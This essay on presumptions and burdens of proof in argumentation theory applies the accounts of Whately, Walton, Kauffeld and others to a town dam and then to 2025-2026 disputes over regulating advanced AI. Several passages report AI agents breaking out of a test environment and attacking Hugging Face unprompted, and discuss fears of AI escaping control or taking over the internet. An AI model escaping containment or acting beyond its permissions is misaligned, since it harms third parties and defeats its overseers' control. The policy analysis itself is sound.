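Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, distinguishes two kinds of presumption instead. A *cognitive* presumption is the most plausible answer for now to a question about what is true, such as the view that the Earth is a globe. A *practical* presumption is a proposition that people act on when they have to decide soon, the evidence is uncertain, and acting on the opposite risks greater harm. One example is a person's presumption that it will rain.

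On the usual view, anyone who rejects either kind of presumption has the burden of proof. Bodlović thinks this hides a difference between two duties. Someone with a *burden of arguing* must give a reason that the other person accepts or is likely to accept. Someone with a *burden of explanation* only has to give the reason behind their own position.

Steve, the flat-Earther, meets a burden of explanation by saying that the government fabricated the evidence, because Diane then knows what to attack. Bodlović therefore holds that a person who rejects a cognitive presumption must give an argument or an explanation, and that both are good replies. To win the discussion, Steve would still need an argument.

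In the practical example, a friend has invited a couple, Mark and Alice, to a party. They would like to go, but not if John, whom they both detest, will be there. There is roughly an even chance that he will, and their train is about to leave. They agree that missing a good party would be better than spending an evening with him, so Mark says they should stay at home. Alice says they should go.

Alice can openly explain that she read in the tea leaves that John won't come, but Mark doesn't believe in tea leaves, so he will still be in doubt and they will stay at home. He didn't need the explanation either, because he already knew what sort of evidence mattered to them both. Bodlović would let Alice explain herself, but he strongly recommends an argument, since time is short and only an argument is likely to change what they do. She could phone John and find out that he is still in Spain.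 She could also give Mark a reason to go that doesn't depend on where John is, for instance that their host is about to emigrate. She would then be questioning whether missing the party is the smaller harm.

New doubts also affect the two kinds of presumption differently. Suppose Andy sees a cat in a tree and presumes it is his, and Jane tells him that the neighbour has one exactly like it. Bodlović holds that Andy's presumption fails if he had no other reason to think his cat was there. But when Anne learned that the weather forecast was a joke, she still had a reason to take her umbrella, because her presumption exists as a result of doubt about the facts.

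Godden argues that "presumably" has only the practical sense, in which case Diane's claim is simply well supported. Bodlović calls these concerns plausible but sets them aside. Even if Godden is right about the word, Steve's position still differs from Alice's, because Alice has to decide before her train leaves, while Steve and Diane can argue about the Earth for years.

### Which accounts cover what

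Most of the earlier accounts say something about both claims and proposals, but few treat them alike.

| Account | Burden for claims | Burden for proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Whately | On whoever disputes a prevailing opinion | On whoever wants to change an existing arrangement |
| Academic policy debate | On the affirmative, if the judge treats the resolution as a hypothesis | On the side that wants a change of policy |
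| Rescher | On whoever makes the claim, though others must answer once it is plausible | None of its own, only for the facts it relies on |
| Ullmann-Margalit | On whoever denies a presumed fact, when somebody has to act on it | None of its own, only for such facts |
| Kauffeld | On an accuser, once the accused denies the charge | On the proposer, from the start |
| Pragma-dialectics | On anyone who holds a standpoint | The same |
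| Walton | On whoever undertakes to prove something | On people who defend a particular solution |
| Formal models | Wherever the law places it | None of its own, only for the facts that a ruling requires |
| Hahn and Oaksford | None, only degrees of belief | A threshold of conviction for acting |

Ullmann-Margalit is the hardest to place, because her presumptions concern facts but guide action. They are practical presumptions in Bodlović's sense.

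Pragma-dialecticians apply the same rule to claims and proposals, but it works less well at the end of a discussion about a proposal. If Ida and Paul disagree about whether the fig tree is getting too much water, they can't both be right, so at least one of them should withdraw their claim. When Eric wants a higher speed limit and Peter doesn't, Eric may show that journeys would be shorter and Peter may show that more people would die. Neither has refuted the other, and they may still disagree about what to do.

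### A town that needs water

Suppose a town's river has run low in two of the last five summers, and the council asks what to do. Petra, an engineer, recommends a dam. Luis, an angler, says a dam would wipe out the river's salmon.

Walton uses a dam as an example too. Legislators debating one may ask engineers what it would cost and ecologists what it would do to the river, and for a while the deliberation becomes an information-seeking dialogue. Petra's council could do the same. But Luis has made a claim rather than answered a question as an expert, so the council can ask him for evidence.

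If he has none, and a biologist reports that salmon get past similar dams, Luis loses the point about the fish. But the burden of proof for the decision stays with Petra, who still has to show that the dam is worth its cost and the loss of the valley behind it. Luis can accept everything she says about rainfall and still vote against her, because he would rather put up with hosepipe bans than lose the valley.

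The council could also shift the burden of proof on the factual question. Since a lost salmon run may never recover, the council could adopt a precautionary rule and treat the salmon as doomed unless Petra shows that they will survive. This is a practical presumption, so the biologist doesn't have to believe it. If Luis sent his claim to a fisheries journal, the editor would still ask him for evidence. The burden for the same claim would then fall on Luis at the journal and on Petra at the council.

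Petra can reply that a town without water would suffer severe harm too, and ask the council to presume another drought unless Luis shows that there won't be one. Precaution supports both presumptions, as it did with chlorinated water, so the councillors have to decide which harm is worse, and they may reasonably disagree.

### What would settle the dispute

A proposal may just be a claim about what people ought to do. If there is a correct answer about whether the town ought to build the dam, then either Petra or Luis is mistaken, and the same kind of burden could cover both the claim about the fish and the decision about the dam. Kock needs cases in which people agree on all the facts, make no mistakes, and still choose differently. His euro voters may be examples, but someone who thinks national identity has a correct weight would say that some of them misjudged it. A theory of burdens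 can't settle whether values have correct weights, which is a question for moral philosophy.

Kock's claim about social harm would be easier to test. Researchers could have two groups of councillors debate the same proposed dam. They would tell one group that it must accept the proposal if it can't refute an argument for it, and the other that it may concede an argument and still vote against the dam. If the second group conceded more and listeners understood both cases better, the experiment would provide the evidence that Kock's claim now lacks.

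With either result, the biologist could still leave the question of the salmon open, but the council would need a rule for what happens when its members remain in doubt. Kock explains how each councillor may weigh the reasons, but his account doesn't tell the council whether to build if its members split evenly.

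## The status quo and the proponent in disputes over advanced AI

Petra and Luis disagreed about whether their town should build a dam, but both knew it didn't have one. People who argue about advanced AI often disagree about what is already in place, so each side can see the other as the one proposing a change. In statements from 2025 and 2026, they treat at least four different things as the status quo: a world in which no machine outperforms people, the practice of building ever stronger systems, existing law, and the opinion of most experts or voters.

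### A world without superintelligence

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. In October 2025 campaigners published a Statement on Superintelligence, announced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

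Some people want superintelligence banned until there is a consensus that it is safe and the public supports building it. They treat its absence as the status quo, which should continue while people are in doubt, so anyone who wants to build it is the proponent. A company could answer every critic in a debate and still not have produced a consensus. Public support isn't a matter of proof, since voters might accept that a system was safe and still reject it because it would put them out of work.

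The signatories are also proposing something, since a prohibition would be a new law. They can consistently hold that developers must justify superintelligence to everyone and that the signatories must justify the ban to legislators.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter rule in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently. This ban resembles the conclusive presumption that a child under seven cannot commit a felony, because no evidence of safety could lift it. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, whatever developers had shown by then. Afterwards, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders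 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can claim to defend the status quo only while superintelligence does not exist, and whether it exists depends on the definition. The bill's official summary covers systems that match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives a narrower definition, under which a system must exceed people across most domains. A company could argue that products already on sale meet the broader definition. If that were right, the ban would apply to existing products, and its supporters could no longer claim only to be preserving the status quo.

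### The practice of building stronger systems

Other writers treat what AI companies already do as the status quo. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes "the current status quo" as a race among a handful of companies for customers and investors. He calls it a recipe for the worst possible outcomes and denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. Like Ehninger and Brockriede, he can call an arrangement the status quo without implying that it has any merit.

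Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues as someone asking for a change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

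Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He does not want anyone to stop training models. He thinks a 2023 proposal to pause made little sense because its supporters couldn't say what they would do with the extra time. He believes the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that today's models are worth studying. So he expects people who want to slow down to say how they would use the time, as he did of those in 2023, and thinks that only now can they do so.

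President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." If growth is the status quo, anyone who wants to slow it has to say why. But Trump also announced in the speech that his government would replace the phrase "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, and Common Dreams thought he was unaware that "superintelligence" has a specific meaning, so he may only have meant that he favours AI.

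Chinese critics took the ranking of countries as the status quo. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's dominance of the technology. On that reading, a slowdown would change how companies work in order to keep the United States ahead.

Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It argues partly from Amodei's record. In 2019, when he was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, and no catastrophe followed. The article concludes that people should "demand evidence" for the next warning. It also responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and warned that companies were gambling with people's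 lives. It asks him which decisions had endangered anyone, what evidence showed the danger, and which safeguards would help.

Those are reasonable questions to put to Coxon. The point that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization" is weaker, because nobody predicted it would. The fears the article lists were about fake news, impersonation and spam.

People who agree to start from current practice can still disagree about what it is. Suppose a village has built ten houses a year since 1990. A resident who wants to keep things as they are might mean that the village should stay at its present size, or that it should keep growing by ten houses a year. Both the size and the growth rate are accurate descriptions of current practice, but building the next house would change the size, and banning it would change the growth rate.

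Blaze Media takes the growth of AI as given, whereas a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 starts from AI's present level. Four nonprofit groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the groups want an immediate order to stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best current ones. The complaint, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, objects that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The order would leave today's products on the market. If the court applied it to each company separately, it would also preserve their ranking, because companies with weaker models could not catch up.

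### The law as it stands

American law leaves most decisions about advanced AI, including whether to train a new model, to the developers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that the process is voluntary. A developer who appeals to the existing law can therefore say that whoever wants restrictions, as Sanders and Casar do, must first persuade a legislature to pass them.

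This starting point is unstable in an unusual way because AI advances much faster than legislation. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If a legislature does nothing for four years, the same law will permit far more powerful systems than any that existed at the start, so defending the existing law for the sake of continuity may preserve very little continuity.

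Critics of the companies also appeal to existing law. The nonprofits claim that the companies already break a Californian statute against unfair competition by creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems. If they are right, the developers are the ones who have departed from the status quo. But as plaintiffs, the nonprofits have to prove it. They rely heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the nonprofits' claim that the defendants know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". The leaders' admissions would help to show a risk, but the plaintiffs would still have to connect it to the statute.

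Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want orders that would bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. Those states would first have to win their cases, but OpenAI would then bear the burden of proof for every self-improving model it wanted to build.

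Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty under international law to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle, which they say courts and treaties have extended from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires governments to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction. If they are right, a government that leaves AI unregulated has the burden of justifying that choice.

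A duty on governments to act does not by itself place a burden of proof on developers. Druzin and colleagues concede that the reading of the precautionary principle that reverses the burden lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues can still cite a few precedents for reversing it. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, for example, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that dumping would be harmless.

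They still think it logical to put the burden on AI developers, and draw on Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent in a case about nuclear tests. He argued that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. Roman jurists moved burdens for the same reason. This is a good argument about what is in a company's own files, such as internal test results or reports of agents that broke out of a test environment. It is less convincing about extinction, because one of the main complaints against AI companies is that they don't understand their systems either.

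Druzin and colleagues could answer that a developer who doesn't understand a system shouldn't sell it. But that argument would rest on which mistake would be worse, no longer on who has the information. They also want governments to keep products off the market until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood", a standard that probably no AI model now on sale, and few medicines, could meet.

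### What experts and the public think

Neither side can claim that experts have settled the matter. Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens human existence. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers, a worrying minority, thought it could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The industry group Chamber of Progress, opposing a Californian safety bill, dismissed such scenarios as having "no basis in reality".

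While experts remain divided, the side that needs a consensus loses. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a consensus that it is safe, so division would keep the prohibition in place. If regulators had to wait for a consensus that AI is dangerous, the same division would let companies carry on developing it.

The two sides can agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about who has failed to make a case. In 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four. That estimate would be far too low if critics had to show that disaster was more likely than not, and far too high if developers had to show beyond reasonable doubt that there would be no disaster. The nonprofits' complaint calls the odds that companies assign to catastrophe "intolerably high", which implies that the companies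 have the burden of proof, or at least that a one in four risk is enough to meet anyone else's.

A comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a poll summary reporting that only 5 per cent of people supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Almost two-thirds thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it had been proven safe. Whately gave one presumption to existing arrangements and another to prevailing opinion. Here the first favours continuing rapid development and the second favours restricting it.

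Voters may have confirmed the poll in the midterm elections of November 2026. Stanton reports that one observer afterward described them as "unhappy about AI". We can't tell from this what they want to keep. People worried about mass unemployment might prefer slower adoption at work, and people worried about cyberattacks might accept any number of new models if the companies kept them secure.

Opinion within the industry has also moved quickly. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that many technology leaders disagreed with the call for a pause in 2023. When Amodei asked for a slower pace three years later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with him, though others, including the investor David Sacks, questioned his motives. A presumption based on what industry leaders think would have shifted over those three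 years from opposing a slowdown to favouring one, even though no law required anyone to slow down.

### What developers have to show, and when

Several safety-critical industries place the burden of persuasion on the operator, who has to present a *safety case*, normally before a system goes into operation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A reviewer can reject it because of a gap in the argument, without having to prove that the system is dangerous.

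AI companies have mostly bound themselves with promises. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge required Anthropic to satisfy itself that its safeguards were good enough before going on. A competitor's progress can now release it from that requirement, even though such progress is no evidence that the safeguards work.

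In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how he would discover that he was wrong, and asks for "a much better safety case". Amodei's promise would let Anthropic continue while it was undecided about safety, whereas an undecided reviewer would not approve a safety case.

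Laws and proposals differ in what they require, and some of them require nothing.

| Measure | What the developer has to show | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing, though it may share its models | The federal government | Before release |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | That it has tested the model and reduced serious risks | The European Commission's AI Office | From release onwards |
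| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | That it has a safety plan, and any serious incidents | The public and the state | The plan in advance, incidents within 72 hours |
| Amodei's proposed legislation, November 2026 | A risk assessment, results of independent tests, and that it meets safety thresholds | Independent evaluators and the government | Partly before training or internal use |
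| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | That an advanced system meets federal rules | A new federal agency | Before deployment |
| Orders sought by eight states | That self-improving models share human values | Presumably the court | Before developing them |

The New York law requires a developer to disclose its plan and follow it, but not to convince anyone that its model is safe. This requirement is closer to a burden of production than to a burden of persuasion, since a company can meet it with an unconvincing document. The European rules go further, since regulators can fine a company whose precautions are inadequate, but a developer doesn't need their permission to release a general-purpose model. Druzin and colleagues point out that the AI Act bans some uses and requires ways to switch certain systems off safely, but doesn't directly address the risk of extinction.

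Companies can also treat disclosure as a formality. thezvi says that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, but kept its own separate policy. He expects that any developer could manipulate a required risk report, and asks who would decide whether such reports were good enough. If developers choose who judges their reports, they bear little burden of proof.

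The timing of the developer's case matters as much as its content. A rule that applies only before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents broke out of a test environment. Druzin and colleagues quote the view that AI's risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage", but the check they recommend has the same problem, since it comes when a product reaches the market. Amodei's proposal is better in this respect because, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would require risk assessments before a company trained an advanced model or used it internally.

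The proposal also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A waiting period ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe, so it isn't a burden of proof. It is useful only if somebody examines the model in the meantime. Andrew Yoon, of the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the wait is too short.

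Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what a model might do, so regulators could give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". If they are right, no developer can make an honest safety case for a sufficiently powerful model. A strict regulator would then approve nothing, so requiring approval would amount to a ban, and a lenient one would accept evidence that doesn't establish safety. Developers might still be able to make a good case for weaker systems, or for narrower claims, such as that a model has no internet access during training.

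The burden of proof can also fall on the government. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is an industry draft from October 2026. It would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. A regulator who thought that a new model would probably cause a disaster within a few years, but could not show that the disaster was imminent, would have to let the company release it. In his essay, published the following month, Amodei asks for more than the draft offers. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and people harmed by AI to keep their existing right to sue a company that failed to take reasonable care.

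## What each account says about three exchanges on AI risk

Arguments about AI tend to mix a claim about danger, a proposal and a demand for proof. This section uses three short invented exchanges to separate them, which makes it easier to see where the theories of presumption differ. Vera is worried about advanced AI, Omar has no firm view, and Felix runs a company that trains AI models.

- Vera tells Omar, "A system far more capable than people would probably escape their control." Omar replies, "I see no reason to think so."
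- Vera tells Felix the same thing. Felix replies, "It would not; ordinary engineering will keep it safe."
- Vera tells Felix, "Stop training stronger systems until they are shown to be safe." Felix replies, "First show that they are dangerous."

In a reversed version of the last exchange, Felix announces that he will train a larger system, and Vera says, "First show that it is safe."

Few writers have applied argumentation theory to AI risk, and apparently none has used a theory of presumption to decide who should argue first. The nearest academic attempt is *Talking existential risk into being*, which uses Jürgen Habermas's view that speakers claim truth, truthfulness and rightness for what they say. It concludes that the argument that AI could lead to human extinction has problems on all three counts. Felix makes the same three claims when he says that engineering will keep AI safe, so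 the test would apply to him too. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses Walton's schemes and critical questions, but it tests how well language models defend their moral reasoning.

### Omar doubts the claim

Most of the theorists would have Vera argue first, because Omar has claimed nothing. In pragma-dialectics, she holds the only standpoint. A debate judge would treat her statement as the resolution, and Rescher would give her the probative burden. Walton would give her the global burden if she was trying to persuade Omar, but not if he had only asked for her opinion. In the formal models, a claim without an argument is not justified, so she also has the tactical burden unless some rule makes Omar disprove her claim.

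For Kauffeld, Vera's burden would depend on what she was doing when she spoke. If she made the remark in passing, she owes Omar nothing, but if she asked him to spend an evening discussing it, she owes him reasons. Whately would put the burden on whoever disputes the prevailing opinion. That is Vera if most people expect machines to stay under control, and Omar if most have come to share her fear.

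Ullmann-Margalit's account has no rule for this exchange, since neither Vera nor Omar has to act on the answer. Hahn and Oaksford wouldn't require either of them to argue first. They would point out that Vera's "probably" implies a probability above 50 per cent, while Omar's reply is compatible with 40 per cent or one in a million.

People often say "I see no reason to think so" when they mean "It won't happen". In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) argued that there is at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years, that we can't be confident of surviving it for long, and that the risk therefore calls for urgent research and precautions. A reader posting as fergusq replied that there was little or no evidence that such technology was possible soon, and that the burden of proof was on whoever made the claim. So far he was in Omar's position, but he also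 asserted that current AI was not a step towards superintelligence and that something else entirely was needed. A pragma-dialectician would expect him to defend those two claims, because they are standpoints of his own.

Another reader, David Mathers, doubted that the burden of proof was on people who thought the chance was more than negligible, since serious researchers had made such AI their goal. fergusq called this an appeal to authority. A third reader would defer to climate scientists but not to people who expect superintelligence soon. Rescher and Freeman both allow experts to create a presumption, but readers who accepted that rule would have had to agree on who the experts were before applying it.

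### Felix denies the claim

Felix's "It would not" is a stronger claim than Vera's. If the chance of escape were 30 per cent, Vera would be wrong to call it probable, but Felix would also not be justified in ruling it out.

Pragma-dialecticians would say that both Vera and Felix have to defend what they said, and that the only open question is who goes first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser hold that this depends first on the institution in which the discussion takes place, such as a parliament with fixed procedures, and, without one, on what the two already accept. If Vera begins with "You won't like this, but", she shows that she expects opposition, and she has to go first. If she presents the remark to Felix as something she thinks everyone in the field accepts, he has to justify his objection first. Walton would also give each of them a burden if they were trying to persuade each other.

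Rescher's rules for disputations give much the same result. By denying Vera's claim flatly instead of cautiously, Felix has taken on a thesis of his own. He might support it by saying that machines ordinarily stay under control if engineers take ordinary care. Vera could answer with a distinction, saying that this holds only for machines less capable than the engineers. The next move depends on a point they disagree about, which is whether Felix's long record of safe machines or Vera's exception is the more plausible guide.

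Those who deny the danger also rely on premises that others can question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one such argument: AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty is involved, so we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailty. We have other reasons to do that, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. The paper calls the premise that leads to this conclusion open to debate. It needs defending, because people could have good reasons to reduce human frailty and still need to prepare for failure.

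A debate judge would put the burden of proof on only one side. If the resolution is Vera's sentence, a tie goes to Felix, but if it were "Ordinary engineering will keep advanced AI safe", a tie would go to Vera. Whately's answer depends on which opinion prevails, and that may be different among Felix's colleagues than among Vera's, as it was for the Anglican and the Presbyterian.

The web page *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* shows how a formal model handles a dispute with arguments on both sides. It maps part of the debate in the Argument Interchange Format, a standard way of recording arguments so that a computer can evaluate them. One premise, from the philosopher David Chalmers, is roughly that AI more intelligent than people would go on to create AI far more intelligent still. The evaluation changes as the parties add arguments:

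1. The premise and the objections to it attack each other. There are two consistent positions, one that accepts the premise and one that accepts the objections.
2. Chalmers answers the objections. Only the position that accepts the premise is left.
3. A critic replies that growing complexity slows progress, which defeats one of his answers. Now only the position that rejects the premise is left.
4. Chalmers says that this is an objection he has already answered. The critic's reply and his answer attack each other, and there are two positions again.

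The page's author assigns no one the burden of proof and says that breaking the deadlock would take closer work on the opposing arguments. Whichever side had the burden, Chalmers or the critics, would lose at steps 1 and 4. Calegari and Sartor think burdens of proof matter in public discourse and risk management as well as in law, but someone would first have to assign one in this exchange.

On Kauffeld's account, Felix has a burden for a different reason. When he makes his statement to people who live with the risk and who will stop worrying if they believe him, Warnock's conditions for an obligation seem to hold, so he would have to give them reasons. Kauffeld, however, wrote about proposals and accusations. Felix could also say the same thing to a fellow engineer over lunch without having to give reasons.

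Hahn and Oaksford would ask Vera and Felix for their probabilities and the evidence behind them. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) took a similar approach to claims about when AI would transform the world, treating the burden of proof as a choice of prior and comparing several. A critic could note that hardly any century can be the most important one in history. After some adjustments, Karnofsky put the prior that any given century is the most important at about one in a thousand. He thought the chance for this century was at least 15 per cent. To reach 15 per cent from that prior, he would need evidence about 176 times as likely if this is the most important century as if it is not.

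But he could also start from how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much effort they had put in, which gave a prior of about 20 per cent for success by 2100. He believed the chance was about two-thirds, and to raise the prior that far he needed evidence only eight times as likely if he was right as if he was wrong. The two calculations concern related but different claims, which explains part of the gap. Even so, the amount of evidence that people may reasonably demand depends heavily on the comparison they start with. Felix could start from machines in general and Vera from cases in which one group was far more capable than another, and each would think the other had to supply most of the evidence.

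### Vera calls for a halt

Vera would allow systems shown to be safe, and Felix presumably would not train systems shown to be dangerous. They are arguing about systems that haven't been shown to be either, and each wants doubt to count against the other.

Vera is making a proposal, so Kauffeld would have her give reasons for it from the start. But she doesn't have to show that the systems are dangerous, which is what Felix asks for. She proposed to stop until somebody has checked them, so she could meet her burden by arguing that nobody yet knows how to check them and that the harm could be irreversible. In academic debate, Felix's demand covers only the first stock issue. Vera would also have to show that companies won't stop by themselves, that a halt would work, and that its benefits would outweigh its disadvantages. Godden and Wells would add that she must be able to say how a halt is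 possible, for example if companies abroad carry on.

In pragma-dialectics, Vera has to defend her standpoint, while Felix has so far only challenged it. He probably believes that training should continue, but he could go on training without saying so. If he does defend that belief, both have a burden of proof. Walton would agree, since by then each would be defending a particular solution.

If training ever stronger systems is the established practice, Whately would give Felix two presumptions, one against change and one against restrictions. Felix could claim a third by extending to AI models Whately's view that every book, like every person, ought to be presumed harmless until someone proves something against it. Vera could reply that Whately wanted to spare authors the hardship of answering unproven charges, and that an AI model, unlike a book, could break into a computer. She could also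 argue that the status quo is a world without these stronger systems, rather than the practice of training them.

Ullmann-Margalit's account applies now, because somebody has to decide whether to train the next model. But her grounds for choosing a presumption conflict here. Most models so far have done little harm, which favours presuming that the next one is safe. Felix has the test results, which favours presuming that it is dangerous until he produces them. Ullmann-Margalit gives most weight to which mistake would be worse. Vera thinks the worse outcome is losing control of a system that nobody can switch off, while Felix may think it is doing without new medicines or letting a hostile government build advanced AI first.

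Hahn and Oaksford would turn the same comparison into a threshold. If wrongly training a system would be 99 times as bad as wrongly stopping, Vera's halt is justified once the chance of disaster passes 1 per cent. Chappell also relies on a 1 per cent chance, but only to support research and precautions, and he leaves open which precautions. Dare and Kingsbury would probably treat Felix like Tim with his ladder and require him to show that the system is safe, because other people would bear the harm.

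The formal models work with either rule. If the arguments for and against a system's safety are equally strong, Felix is allowed to train it under a rule that requires proof of danger, but not under one that requires proof of safety. Vera and Felix disagree about which rule the models should use.

### Felix announces a larger system

If the burden simply followed whoever wanted a change, it would now pass from Vera to Felix. Whether it does depends on the theory.

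Who speaks first makes no difference for Ullmann-Margalit, the formal modellers, or Hahn and Oaksford, because the system, the evidence and the possible mistakes stay the same. Dare and Kingsbury would still put the burden on Felix.

On Kauffeld's account, Felix owes reasons if he asks a regulator for permission or investors for money. If he already has the money and needs no permission, he is announcing rather than proposing, and he has no burden of proof because he is not asking anyone for anything. Vera took on a burden by suggesting a halt, while Felix can avoid one by acting without consulting her. He may still have a burden if his company has promised to be careful and people have relied on the promise.

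Pragma-dialecticians would look at what Felix and Vera had taken for granted. If everyone expected a larger system this year, Felix has merely informed Vera of the details, so she has to argue first. If his company had said it would not go further without better safeguards, his announcement conflicts with that, and he has to argue first.

For Whately, much depends on how Felix describes the existing arrangement. If it consists of today's systems, a larger system is a change and Vera has a presumption against it. Felix still has a presumption against restrictions, and Whately gave no way to rank the two. If the existing arrangement is the steady growth of systems, Felix has both presumptions, as he did before.

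Godden and Walton quote two versions of Cronkhite's rule for debates, which usually give the same result but don't here. The first gives the presumption to the "position initially attacked", so Vera has the burden because she attacks Felix's plan. The second lets any opponent of a stated proposition wait for a prima facie case, so Vera may wait if Felix's announcement counts as a proposition. A tournament would avoid the problem by choosing a resolution.

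### The verdicts

The table shows who has to argue first in each case.

| Account | Omar doubts | Felix denies | Vera calls for a halt | Felix announces a larger system | What the answer depends on | Do the parties agree on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whately | Vera, unless her view already prevails | Whoever disputes the prevailing view | Vera, if training is the established practice | Vera, if growth is established; otherwise unclear | What is established | No |
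| Policy debate | Vera | Vera, if her claim is the resolution | Vera | Felix, if the resolution is that he should train it | The resolution | Only once someone has chosen it |
| Rescher | Vera | Vera, though Felix has a thesis to defend too | Vera, for any claim of danger | Felix, for any claim of safety | Who asserts what, then which claim is more plausible | On the assertions, but not on plausibility |
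| Ullmann-Margalit | Nobody | Nobody | Whoever rejects the presumption | The same person | Mainly which mistake is worse | No |
| Kauffeld | Vera, if she asked for a hearing | Vera on the same condition, and Felix if people rely on his assurance | Vera | Felix, if he seeks approval or people rely on his promises | What each has undertaken | Often |
| Pragma-dialectics | Vera | Both, in an order that depends on shared premises | Vera, normally | Felix, if he departs from shared premises | What the parties already accept | Sometimes, and they can ask each other |
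| Walton | Vera | Both, in an order they settle at the start | Whoever defends a solution | The same | The purpose of the conversation | Not always |
| Formal models | Vera, unless a rule says otherwise | Whoever the rule names | Whoever the rule names | The same person | A rule and a standard of proof | No |
| Hahn and Oaksford | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Probabilities, and costs when someone has to act | No |
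| Dare and Kingsbury | Vera, and Omar if he holds a view | Both equally | Felix | Felix | Whether a mistake could do serious harm | Partly |

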